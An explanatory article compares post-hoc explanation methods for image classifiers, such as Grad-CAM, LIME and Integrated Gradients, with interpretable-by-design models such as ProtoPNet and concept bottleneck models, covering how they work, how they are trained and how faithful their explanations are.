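# Interpretable-by-design image classifiers compared with post-hoc explanations

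## Two ways to explain an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish", "fire engine" or "black-footed albatross". Since about 2012 nearly all competitive classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on labelled pictures. Such a network outputs a class without an explanation, and researchers have tried to supply one in two ways. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a network after training. A by-design model has an architecture or training procedure meant to yield an explanation along with each prediction. Since the late 2010s researchers have disputed which approach gives the truer account of how a network reached its answer, and what must be given up to get it.

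### From pixels to a class

An image reaches the network as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. In a convolutional network, the older of the two main families, the first layer slides small patterns of weights, called filters, over this grid. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, so the result is large where the image matches the pattern. The results for each filter form a new grid, called a feature map, that records where the filter responded. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, and so on for dozens of layers. Early maps tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and late ones to things like wheels or faces. Vision transformers, the newer family, cut the image into square patches and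 mix information between them at every layer, but they also end with a set of internal features.

The part of the network that turns the image into these features is the backbone. What comes after it is usually short. In a ResNet, a widely used convolutional network, the final layers average each feature map over the whole image and then compute a weighted sum of the averages for every class. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of positions, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that links map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving aside a constant, the score for class $c$ is

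$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}.$$

This raw score is called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits of all classes into probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

The last step of a ResNet-50 is easy to follow, since anyone can list which of its 2,048 final features raised the logit for "goldfish". But the features have no names. Training adjusts all the weights together to make the right answers more probable, and it does not reward a feature for matching something people have a word for. One feature can respond to several unrelated things, and detecting a single visible property can depend on many features. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) attributes both the success of deep networks and the difficulty of interpreting them to using more layers, all trained together, in place of modules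 that people could understand.

Work on explaining image classifiers often uses two collections of photographs, ImageNet and CUB-200-2011 (Caltech-UCSD Birds). The standard benchmark version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes of objects and animals. CUB-200-2011 has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Its annotators also marked the positions of parts such as the beak and recorded attributes such as wing colour, which makes it convenient for explaining predictions through parts or attributes.

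The usual measure of performance is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of test images for which the class with the highest logit is the correct one. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the five with the highest logits. The copy of VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, that Selvaraju and colleagues tested on ImageNet had a top-1 accuracy of just under 70% and a top-5 accuracy of about 89%. Neither figure shows how the network chose its answers. A classifier that recognises gulls by the sea behind them loses no accuracy if the test images of gulls also show the sea.

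### Explaining a model after training

Most post-hoc explanations of image classifiers are attribution maps, which give each pixel or region a number for its importance to one class score. Software usually draws the map as a heat map over the image. Each class has its own map, so a photograph of a cat and a dog has one for "cat" and another for "dog". Three common methods, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, use gradients, the rates at which a score changes as the input or some internal value changes. Two other common methods, LIME and RISE, alter the image and record how the output changes, so they need no access to the network's internals.

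Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel value by the gradient of the class score with respect to that value. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe the product as a linear approximation of how the score would change if the pixel value dropped to zero. The approximation fails where the score has levelled off, because the gradient there is zero even if the pixel helped raise the score to that level.

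Integrated Gradients is a repair for that failure. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a reference image $x'$, usually a black one, move in a straight line to the real image $x$, and accumulate the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The attributions add up to the network's output $F$ for the real image minus its output for the reference. If the black reference image scores near zero, this difference is close to the class score, so the method is close to an exact summary, an attribution whose parts add up to exactly that score.

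Grad-CAM works on feature maps instead of pixels. It averages the gradient of the logit over each map in the last convolutional layer and uses that average as the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells for VGG-16, that is then enlarged to the size of the image.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divides the image into superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels) and makes many copies with random superpixels greyed out. It then fits a small linear model that predicts the network's output from which superpixels are visible, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

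*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) also hides parts of the image at random. It multiplies the image by many random masks, records the class score for each, and averages the masks, weighted by their scores. A pixel is rated as important if the score tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

The five methods measure different things, so two maps for the same network and photograph can disagree without either being wrong. Input×Gradient uses the effect of tiny changes to the picture, while LIME and RISE test what happens when whole regions are hidden. The form of an explanation also limits what it can express. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a list of superpixels can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image.

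Attributions that sum exactly to a model's output can still be hard to interpret. Many standard networks are piecewise linear, meaning that for any one image the network computes a linear function of the pixels. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, point out that Input×Gradient recovers this function except for the bias terms, which are constants added by the layers, so it would be an exact summary of a network without biases. People still find the resulting maps hard to interpret, so standard networks are opaque mainly because the function itself is hard to read, rather than because it is unavailable.

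### Building the explanation in

By-design models instead change the network itself. Prototype networks score parts of an image by their similarity to prototypes, which are stored feature vectors that the user sees as patches of training images, and this similarity is the explanation. Concept bottleneck models first predict a list of named attributes, or concepts, such as "red wing", and then predict the class from that list, which serves as the explanation. B-cos networks explain the class score with an attribution map. This summary of the score is exact because the network's whole computation reduces to one linear map per image, and training pushes that linear map towards patterns people can recognise.

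In each case the explanation comes from the computation that produced the prediction, whereas a post-hoc explanation comes from a second computation about the first. Models with built-in explanations are also called "intrinsic", "ante-hoc" or "inherently interpretable". *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) treats the two approaches as rival schools with incompatible beliefs. Supporters of by-design models hold that only models designed to be explained can be explained faithfully. Supporters of post-hoc methods hold that explaining other models is hard but possible, and that designing for explanation restricts a model more than necessary.

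By-design classifiers often constrain only part of the network. A typical prototype network compares feature vectors in a way anyone can check, but an ordinary backbone produces those vectors, and it is as hard to interpret as any other. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, a post-hoc proposal from 2026, also objects that by-design concept models replace the classifier's final layers with a newly trained predictor, so the explained model is no longer the deployed one. A hospital that wants to know why its existing ResNet misclassified a scan learns little from a different network. The weakness of post-hoc methods is that the network would give the same answers whether or not the explanation were true.

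### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms for judging explanations come from research on language. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation of an image classifier is faithful if it reflects what the output depends on.

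Suppose a classifier sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds, and labels a photograph of a gull over the sea "waterbird". A heat map for that prediction highlights only the gull. But when someone pastes the same gull onto a forest, the classifier changes its answer to "landbird", which shows that the output depended on the water. The heat map is plausible because a person would go by the gull, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the water.

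Researchers built the Waterbirds dataset to provoke this kind of mistake by pasting birds from the CUB photographs onto scenes of land or water. According to *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training set have water behind them, so a network can do well in training by classifying the background.

Attribution maps sometimes expose such a shortcut. In *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024), Grad-CAM maps for a standard ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds highlight the background, though the evidence is a handful of example pictures. In a small experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs so that it told wolves from huskies by the snow. Of 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before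 seeing LIME's explanations and 25 did afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

Snow, however, is a cue that people can see and name, and suspecting a cue is a large part of detecting it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on artefacts that the user of the explanation did not know about. The post-hoc methods they tried were ineffective at revealing this reliance, especially for inconspicuous artefacts such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also produced false alarms, indicating dependence on an artefact that the model did not use.

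A map that fits the object well is also weak evidence that the network relies on the object. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) added noise separately to the object and the background in a ten-class task, and measured how far the accuracy of many networks fell. All the networks scored above 90% on clean images. For birds and ships, noise in the background often reduced accuracy more than noise on the object. The networks differed widely in how much they depended on backgrounds, but on average their Grad-CAM maps overlapped the outlines of the objects to much the same degree. Someone who chose between these networks by how well the maps fit the object would have missed most of the difference.

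Training a network until its maps look better does not help either. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined explanation-guided learning, which uses explanations as an extra training signal. In its controlled tests, a network could produce more plausible maps without relying less on shortcuts, or behave better without producing more plausible maps.

Human-drawn outlines are the wrong way to measure how faithfully an explanation reflects the model. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A map that correctly includes the road would be rated lower because the road falls outside the box around the car. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in the assessment, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Researchers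 instead use interventions such as the deletion test, which removes parts of the image and checks whether the model's score changes as the explanation implies. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to pass every such test, since any explanation simplifies, and they recommend judging faithfulness by degree.

### By-design models as a baseline

If faithfulness is a matter of degree, a by-design model can serve as a baseline: its built-in explanation is the standard, and post-hoc explanations of ordinary models are judged by how near they come to it. (In work on Integrated Gradients, "baseline" instead means the black reference image.) In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) made this kind of comparison. They applied all five of the methods above, among others, to standard networks such as ResNet-34, and scored the resulting maps against the built-in maps of B-cos versions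 of the same architectures. They also applied the post-hoc methods to the B-cos networks.

Comparing a post-hoc explanation of a standard network with the built-in explanation of a B-cos network changes both the explanation method and the model. If Grad-CAM scores poorly on a ResNet, it may be misdescribing the ResNet, or the ResNet may use the image so diffusely that even an accurate map would look untidy. Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier met a version of this problem when they could think of no empirical test that separated a misbehaving attribution method from a misbehaving model. Running every method on the same B-cos network removes that ambiguity, but the network's design favours its built-in explanation.

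Jacovi and Goldberg call inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise" and argue that built-in explanations should face the same tests as post-hoc ones. They cite attention, a component of many language models, as a warning. Researchers took it to be self-explanatory until later work cast doubt on whether it faithfully reflects the model's reasoning.

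## The case for prototype networks

Cynthia Rudin (2018) made the best-known argument for building explanations into a model in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use a model that is interpretable in the first place, rather than an opaque model with a separate explanation. Her paper is mostly about parole, bail and medicine, but she also helped extend the argument to images by co-designing ProtoPNet, the network that most later prototype networks build on.

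### Rudin's argument

Rudin treats a post-hoc explanation as a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the first one does. If it reproduced everything, it would give the same answers in a form people can follow, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong about some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know in which cases. Rudin concludes that the reader can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

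Even an explanation that matches a model's answers can rely on different information. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a simple rule based on race could match many of the model's predictions even though the model does not use race.

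The claim that explanations must sometimes be wrong applies fairly well to LIME, which fits a simpler model, though only around a single image. It applies less well to Grad-CAM, whose heat maps make no predictions and so can't disagree with the network in this sense. Rudin objects that heat maps show where the network finds its evidence but not what it does with that evidence. She prints two maps for one photograph of a husky, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

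Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It uses more than 130 inputs, yet on data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences did about as well. She expects such cases because a finite set of data usually leaves many different models nearly tied for best, a group known as the Rashomon set. If the group is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to understand. Rudin even suggests considering a legal mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, would forbid deploying a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

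Rudin acknowledges that the Rashomon argument is a conjecture, and her strongest examples use tabular data whose columns already mean something. For images, she could point only to early prototype networks. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) has since described a way to find many near-optimal ProtoPNets for the same task, the first approximation of a Rashomon set in computer vision. Because the search covers only ProtoPNets, it supports the idea that a task can have many good models but doesn't show whether the best ProtoPNet is as accurate as the best opaque classifier.

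Images also need their own definition of interpretability, because people can understand a short list of rules about age and past arrests but not one about pixels. Rudin starts from the way experts explain a visual judgement to each other, by pointing to parts of the image and saying why those parts matter. A birdwatcher might say that a bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like a typical clay-colored sparrow's.

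### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) turned this way of explaining into a network architecture called ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network". They tested it mainly on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and cropped each photograph to the bird.

The first stage is an ordinary convolutional backbone, such as a ResNet or VGG network pretrained on ImageNet, with two small extra layers. It turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid of locations. Each location holds a feature vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes the image around that location.

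The network also stores ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all. A prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the grid, so the network can measure how far apart the two are. For a grid vector $z$ and a prototype $p$, let $d^2 = \lVert z-p\rVert^2$ be the squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The similarity score is

$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon},$$

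where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the two vectors are identical. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a squared distance of 0 gives a score of about 9.21, a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69, and a squared distance of 9 gives 0.11. The curve is very steep near zero, so a prototype contributes a lot only when some part of the image matches it almost exactly.

Each prototype now has 49 scores, one per location, and the network keeps only the highest. This step, called max-pooling, means that a matching head counts equally wherever it appears in the picture, and that a second, weaker match adds nothing. Write $g_j$ for the score that prototype $j$ has left. The logit for class $c$ is a weighted sum over all 2,000 prototypes, with no added constant:

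$$S^c = \sum_j w_{c,j}\, g_j.$$

Chen and colleagues follow one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker through the network. The bird's head scores 6.499 against a prototype showing the head of a red-bellied woodpecker, and its wing scores 4.392 against another of that species' prototypes. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, those scores correspond to squared distances of roughly 0.0014 and 0.012. The weight between each prototype and its own class is 1 at the start of training, and at that weight the two matches add $6.499 + 4.392 = 10.891$ to the woodpecker logit. The other eight woodpecker prototypes add their own scores. The network computes the same sum for each of the other 199 species and predicts the species with the highest total.

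### Training the prototypes

Training uses only the species label of each photograph, with no labels for parts such as the head or wings. It has three stages, which can be repeated.

In the first stage, training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together and holds the final weights fixed. It minimises the usual classification loss, which is high when the network gives the right class a low probability, plus two further terms. Let $Z_i$ be the 49 vectors of training image $i$, $y_i$ its species, $P_{y_i}$ the ten prototypes of that species, and $n$ the number of images. The terms are

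$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\,\min_{p \in P_{y_i}}\,\min_{z\in Z_i}\lVert z-p\rVert^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\,\min_{p \notin P_{y_i}}\,\min_{z\in Z_i}\lVert z-p\rVert^2.$$

The clustering term, Clst, is small when every image has at least one location close to a prototype of its own species. The separation term, Sep, is small when every location in the image is far from the prototypes of all other species. A prototype that matches a feature shared by many species therefore raises the loss, so training steers prototypes towards features typical of one species.

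The fixed weights are 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class, so a sparrow that resembles a woodpecker prototype gets a lower sparrow score. The matching location doesn't have to be on the bird, though, and some prototypes end up representing background. Chen and colleagues found that the training patches closest to these prototypes usually come from a mixture of species, and they use this pattern to remove the prototypes automatically.

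After the first stage, a prototype is a list of numbers not yet linked to any image. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from any training image of the same species. The prototype is then exactly the vector that the backbone computed for one location in one training photograph.

Moving the prototypes could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that small movements won't change a correct and sufficiently confident prediction, but the guarantee is weak. With $m$ prototypes per class, the theorem's bound on the shift in each logit is $m\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1 and is tied to how far the prototypes may move. For ten prototypes, this bound is between 6.9 and 8.1, however small the movement. The guarantee therefore applies only if the highest logit exceeds the next by about 14 or more. For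 other predictions, the argument that projection does little harm depends on the clustering term having already brought each prototype close to a real patch.

The last stage refits the final-layer weights and keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed. It penalizes the size of every weight between a prototype and a class other than its own, which brings most of the weights that started at −0.5 to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues want to remove these weights' influence because they represent reasoning by elimination, such as concluding that a bird is one species because part of it doesn't look like another. The score for a species then depends almost entirely on resemblance to that species.

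### From similarity scores to a picture

To show where a prototype matches a new photograph, the software enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores to 224 by 224 and lays it over the image as a heat map. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel whose value is in the top 5%. The software applies the same procedure to the training photograph that supplied the prototype, and the resulting patch represents the prototype vector on screen. An explanation is a table that pairs each prototype's patch with the matching region of the new photograph and lists the similarity score, the weight and the product of the two.

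The rectangle is a rough guide. The top 5% of a 224 by 224 image is about 2,500 pixels, which would fill a square 50 pixels wide if they were all together. If they are in two separate places, the rectangle also has to cover everything in between. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, show a rectangle that is much too big, from a ProtoPNet trained on computer-generated birds. It covers nearly the whole bird and gives the eyes an importance of 333, while the similarity map gives them zero.

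Proponents of prototype networks recommend using the similarity maps directly. Multiplying each map by its prototype's weight and adding up the results gives a single attribution map for the class, which researchers can compare with one from Grad-CAM. This map is an inexact summary because only the peak of each similarity map contributes to the class score. A table listing each prototype's peak similarity multiplied by its weight is exact, since these products add up to the class score over all 2,000 prototypes.

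### Fewer prototypes and looser shapes

In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) point out that a user who wants to understand one ProtoPNet prediction in full has to go through all two thousand prototypes. Their alternative, ProtoTree, arranges prototypes in a decision tree, with one at each fork. The network finds the location in the image closest to the prototype, at distance $d$, and sends the image right with probability $e^{-d}$ and left otherwise. A distance of 0.1 gives a 90% chance of going right, and a distance of 2 gives 14%.

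During training, the image follows both branches at every fork, and the prediction averages over all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. Once the tree is trained, the user can follow only the likelier branch at each fork. On the CUB birds, this gave the same answer as the full average for 98.7% of test images, after at most nine forks. The tree started with 511 prototypes, and about 202 remained after Nauta and colleagues removed the branches that did not favour any species. By the end of training, the average prototype was only 0.002 away from a real patch, and replacing prototypes with real patches (projection) left accuracy unchanged.

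Each path through the tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about visual features. For example, a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye lead to "scarlet tanager". The tree can also show when the classifier relies on an irrelevant feature. One published tree separates gray catbirds from black terns by checking for a green leaf.

In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) criticize trees for relying on absent features. A tree might call a bird a sparrow because it lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, but many other birds lack them too. Their own design, ProtoPool, returns to adding up resemblances to prototypes but lets species share the prototypes. Prothonotary warblers and Wilson's warblers are both mostly yellow, so they can use the same yellow-feather prototypes. Each class has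 a small number of slots, and training gradually settles which prototype from a common pool of 202 goes into each slot. A penalty discourages a class from filling several slots with the same prototype.

ProtoPool also changes the similarity score. In ProtoPNet, a prototype can score highly by resembling everything in the image, as a patch of plain sky might. ProtoPool subtracts the average score over all locations from the highest score, so a prototype that matches every location equally well scores zero. In one example, the highest score is 6.10 and the average is 0.52, which gives 5.58.

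*Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProtoViT, which replaces the convolutional backbone with a vision transformer and changes the shape of a prototype. A rectangular patch often contains several features, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered. A ProtoViT prototype is a group of up to four small vectors, each matching one square patch of the image. The network first pairs the vector and patch that are most alike, then sets both aside and looks for the next best pair among the neighbouring patches, and so on. The matched patches therefore stay together but can follow a curved neck or an angled tail.

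ProtoViT measures the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 to 1, and adds up the results. Training can drop vectors that don't belong with the rest of their group, and the network then scales the sum back up. If three of four vectors remain, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the total of 2.4 becomes $2.4 \times 4/3 = 3.2$. Since each vector belongs to one square of the image, the software can outline those squares without enlarging a coarse grid. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the attention layers have already mixed information from the rest of the picture into each vector, and that deep convolutional backbones have the same problem.

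### Prototypes on large pretrained backbones

All these designs retrain the backbone along with the prototypes. Since 2025, several groups have instead frozen a large pretrained vision model and trained only a small prototype layer on top, which takes much less computation. *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) does this with DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and with a version of CLIP, which learned from images and their captions. Its network, ProtoFM, has about 1.3 million trainable parameters. It scores each prototype by averaging its best few matches in the image, then multiplies that score by a weight that can't be negative. On the CUB bird dataset, the DINOv2 version uses 74 prototypes in total and about six per prediction.

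Turbé and colleagues note that most prototype networks display only three or four prototypes per prediction, and that these often account for less than half of the final score. They want every explanation to state what share of the score the displayed prototypes cover, as their own explanations do.

Work from 2026 has gone further in the same direction. *ProtoQuant* (2026) puts a fixed set of prototypes on top of a frozen backbone, either a transformer or a convolutional network. It does about as well on ImageNet as other prototype networks, though earlier ones had struggled on data of that size. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) uses unchanged features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, to avoid overfitting a small set of wildlife photographs. Its prototypes are sets of vectors with no fixed size or layout, so one prototype can cover a curved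 horn. *DisParQ* (2026) learns a large dictionary of parts without class labels. *OPAL* (2026) addresses the complaint that ProtoPNet's separate training stages and extra loss terms are a burden by training everything in one stage.

### Why a match counts as the model's reasoning

Chen and colleagues base their claim on the prototypes' role in the computation, writing that their network's explanations are "actually used during classification". Rudin likewise calls these explanations the actual computations of the model. The logit is only a weighted sum of the similarity scores, so lowering one score by 1 lowers the logit by that prototype's weight. Anyone with the scores and weights can redo the last steps by hand and get the same class.

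They contrast this with two kinds of explanation available from other networks. An attention network can show which part of the image it weighted most, but it offers no example that the part resembles. Someone could also find the training patches that most strongly activate a filter in an ordinary network and call them prototypes. But the network never compares anything with those patches, so the explanation may not match how it reached its decision. Even *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which proposes a different by-design model for chest X-rays, accepts the distinction and describes ProtoPNet's decision as explicitly constructed from its prototype matches.

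The claim that prototype networks are interpretable covers how they compare image patches with prototypes and sum the similarity scores, but not the backbone that computes the features. Critics such as Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, object that patches can be close in the network's feature space without looking alike to a person.

Supporters also disagree about whether the claim needs projection. Ma and colleagues argue that it does, because without projection prototypes are "arbitrary learned tensors" and the nearest training patch could be any distance away, so showing it to the user explains nothing. They mention ProtoPFormer, an earlier transformer design that omitted projection because it reduced accuracy, and take the drop as a sign that its prototypes weren't close to any real patch.

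Turbé and colleagues deliberately omit projection. They cite research on human memory in which people represent a category either by several remembered examples or by an abstract average, and a single patch is neither. ProtoFM therefore illustrates each prototype with several of its nearest patches. Ma and colleagues have the better argument on whether the explanation is literally true, because after projection the score is the similarity to the patch on the screen. Without projection, the patches only illustrate the prototype, and how well they do so depends on how close they lie to it. Turbé and colleagues print each patch's similarity to the prototype above it, so users can at least check how close it is.

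## The case for concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model explains its predictions in words, because it predicts the class from scores for named concepts such as "red wing". A prototype network, by contrast, can show that a bird's wing resembles a wing in a training photograph, but not whether the resemblance is in the colour, the shape or the stripes.

Researchers built classifiers of this kind for faces and animals around 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea and gave it its current name in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They tested it on the CUB bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts. They also used it to grade arthritis in knee x-rays on a four-level scale, with ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

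### Two models in a row

The first model, the encoder $g$, turns an image $x$ into one score for each of $k$ concepts. The second, the predictor $f$, turns those scores into a class:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x)).$$

The encoder is an ordinary network with one layer resized to have $k$ outputs. For the birds, the predictor is a single linear layer, which gives each species a weighted sum of the concept scores. For the x-rays, it is a small three-layer network.

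Suppose a bird classifier has only three concepts, "red breast", "crest" and "black wing", and gives a photograph the scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. If the weights for "scarlet tanager" are 2, −1 and 1, and there is no added constant, the logit is

$$2(0.9) - 1(0.2) + 1(0.6) = 1.8 - 0.2 + 0.6 = 2.2.$$

The three products explain the prediction exactly, because they add up to the logit. The red breast raised the tanager's logit most, the black wing raised it less, and the faint sign of a crest lowered it slightly. If the weights for "northern cardinal", a red bird with a crest and red wings, are 2, 1 and −1, its logit is 1.4, which is lower than the tanager's, so the model predicts a tanager.

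Proponents such as Koh and colleagues claim that the prediction "relies on the input $x$ entirely through the bottleneck", meaning that the class depends on the image only through the $k$ concept scores. This follows from the architecture, because the predictor never receives the image. Two photographs with identical concept scores must therefore get the same class, however different they look.

The claim does not cover how the encoder computes its scores, which is as hard to follow as the backbone of a prototype network. The score for "black wing" may also contain information about things other than black wings, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out.

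### Three ways to train the model

Each training image needs a class label $y$ and a label $c_j$ for every concept. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them.

Independent training fits the encoder to the concept labels and, separately, fits the predictor to the true concept labels instead of the encoder's scores. The two parts meet only at test time. Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way but then trains the predictor on the encoder's scores, so the predictor can adjust to the encoder's usual mistakes. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

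$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big].$$

The first term penalises wrong classes, the second penalises wrong concepts, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes a standard model that ignores the concept labels, and as $\lambda$ grows large, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

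In joint training, classification errors also change the encoder, so the concept scores can drift from their labels if that helps the classification. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues conclude in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) that joint training gives the best class predictions, independent training gives the most accurate concepts, and sequential training has the drawbacks of both. Their conclusion about sequential training is too general, because sequentially trained models graded x-rays as well as jointly trained ones in the study by Koh and colleagues.

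*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard" for an independently trained model that rounds every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor. A "soft" model is jointly trained and passes on probabilities such as 0.6.

### Correcting a concept

A birdwatcher might notice that the supposed tanager's wing is red and only looks black because it is in shadow. She can change the value of "black wing" from 0.6 to 0. The tanager's logit then falls from 2.2 to 1.6, the cardinal's rises from 1.4 to 2.0, and the model predicts a cardinal. Researchers call this correction an intervention. It requires no retraining, and the birdwatcher only has to recognise the wing's colour, not the species.

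Proponents regard intervention as the design's main advantage over a heat map. Redrawing a Grad-CAM map would not change the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, call intervention "one of the core motivations" for concept bottlenecks, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls it "a key advantage".

Interventions can also show whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if its score for joint space narrowing were low. They reveal how the model's prediction depends on its concept scores, but they do not show what causes arthritis. In an example from Koh and colleagues, correcting the model's swelling score could improve its prediction even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

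Researchers can look for concepts in a standard model after training by fitting a probe, a small linear model that predicts a concept from the network's internal features. In Koh and colleagues' tests on birds, the probes got about 9% of concept labels wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe would not permit an intervention, because nobody knows how to change the features so that only one concept changes.

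To measure the benefit of interventions, Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the root-mean-square error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Interventions on the bird images were more complicated because the sequential and joint predictors use concept logits, and a concept known with certainty would have an infinite logit. They therefore used the 95th percentile of the concept's training logits for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". They also corrected related concepts together, since someone who sees a red wing knows that it isn't black. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups of concepts.

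The benefit of interventions depends on how the model was trained. Independently trained models gained the most, since their predictors had learned from true concept labels. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with $\lambda = 0.01$, correcting its concepts made its grades slightly worse.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a larger simulation on ImageNet. Raising the scores of concepts labelled as present increased accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%. This corrected 41% of the errors and made fewer than 3% of the correct predictions wrong. A control with shuffled concept labels indicated that the gain depended on the concepts' meanings.

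These simulated experts never misjudge a concept. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), real experts and laypeople made the corrections. Their changes usually made the concept values more accurate but mostly did not improve class predictions. The paper interprets this as people adjusting concepts the models were not sensitive to. The evidence for interventions is therefore much stronger in simulation than with real users.

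Concepts may also make a model less dependent on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for testing. The standard model misclassified 63% of the test images and the joint bottleneck model 48%. They think the bottleneck model did better because many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the encoder learns it from images with many different backgrounds. They don't expect the same benefit from every set of concepts.

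### Doing without concept labels

The main practical obstacle is that few image collections have concept labels. Adding them can be worth the effort because it reduces the amount of training data needed. On the x-rays, a sequential bottleneck model matched the standard model with about a quarter of the training data.

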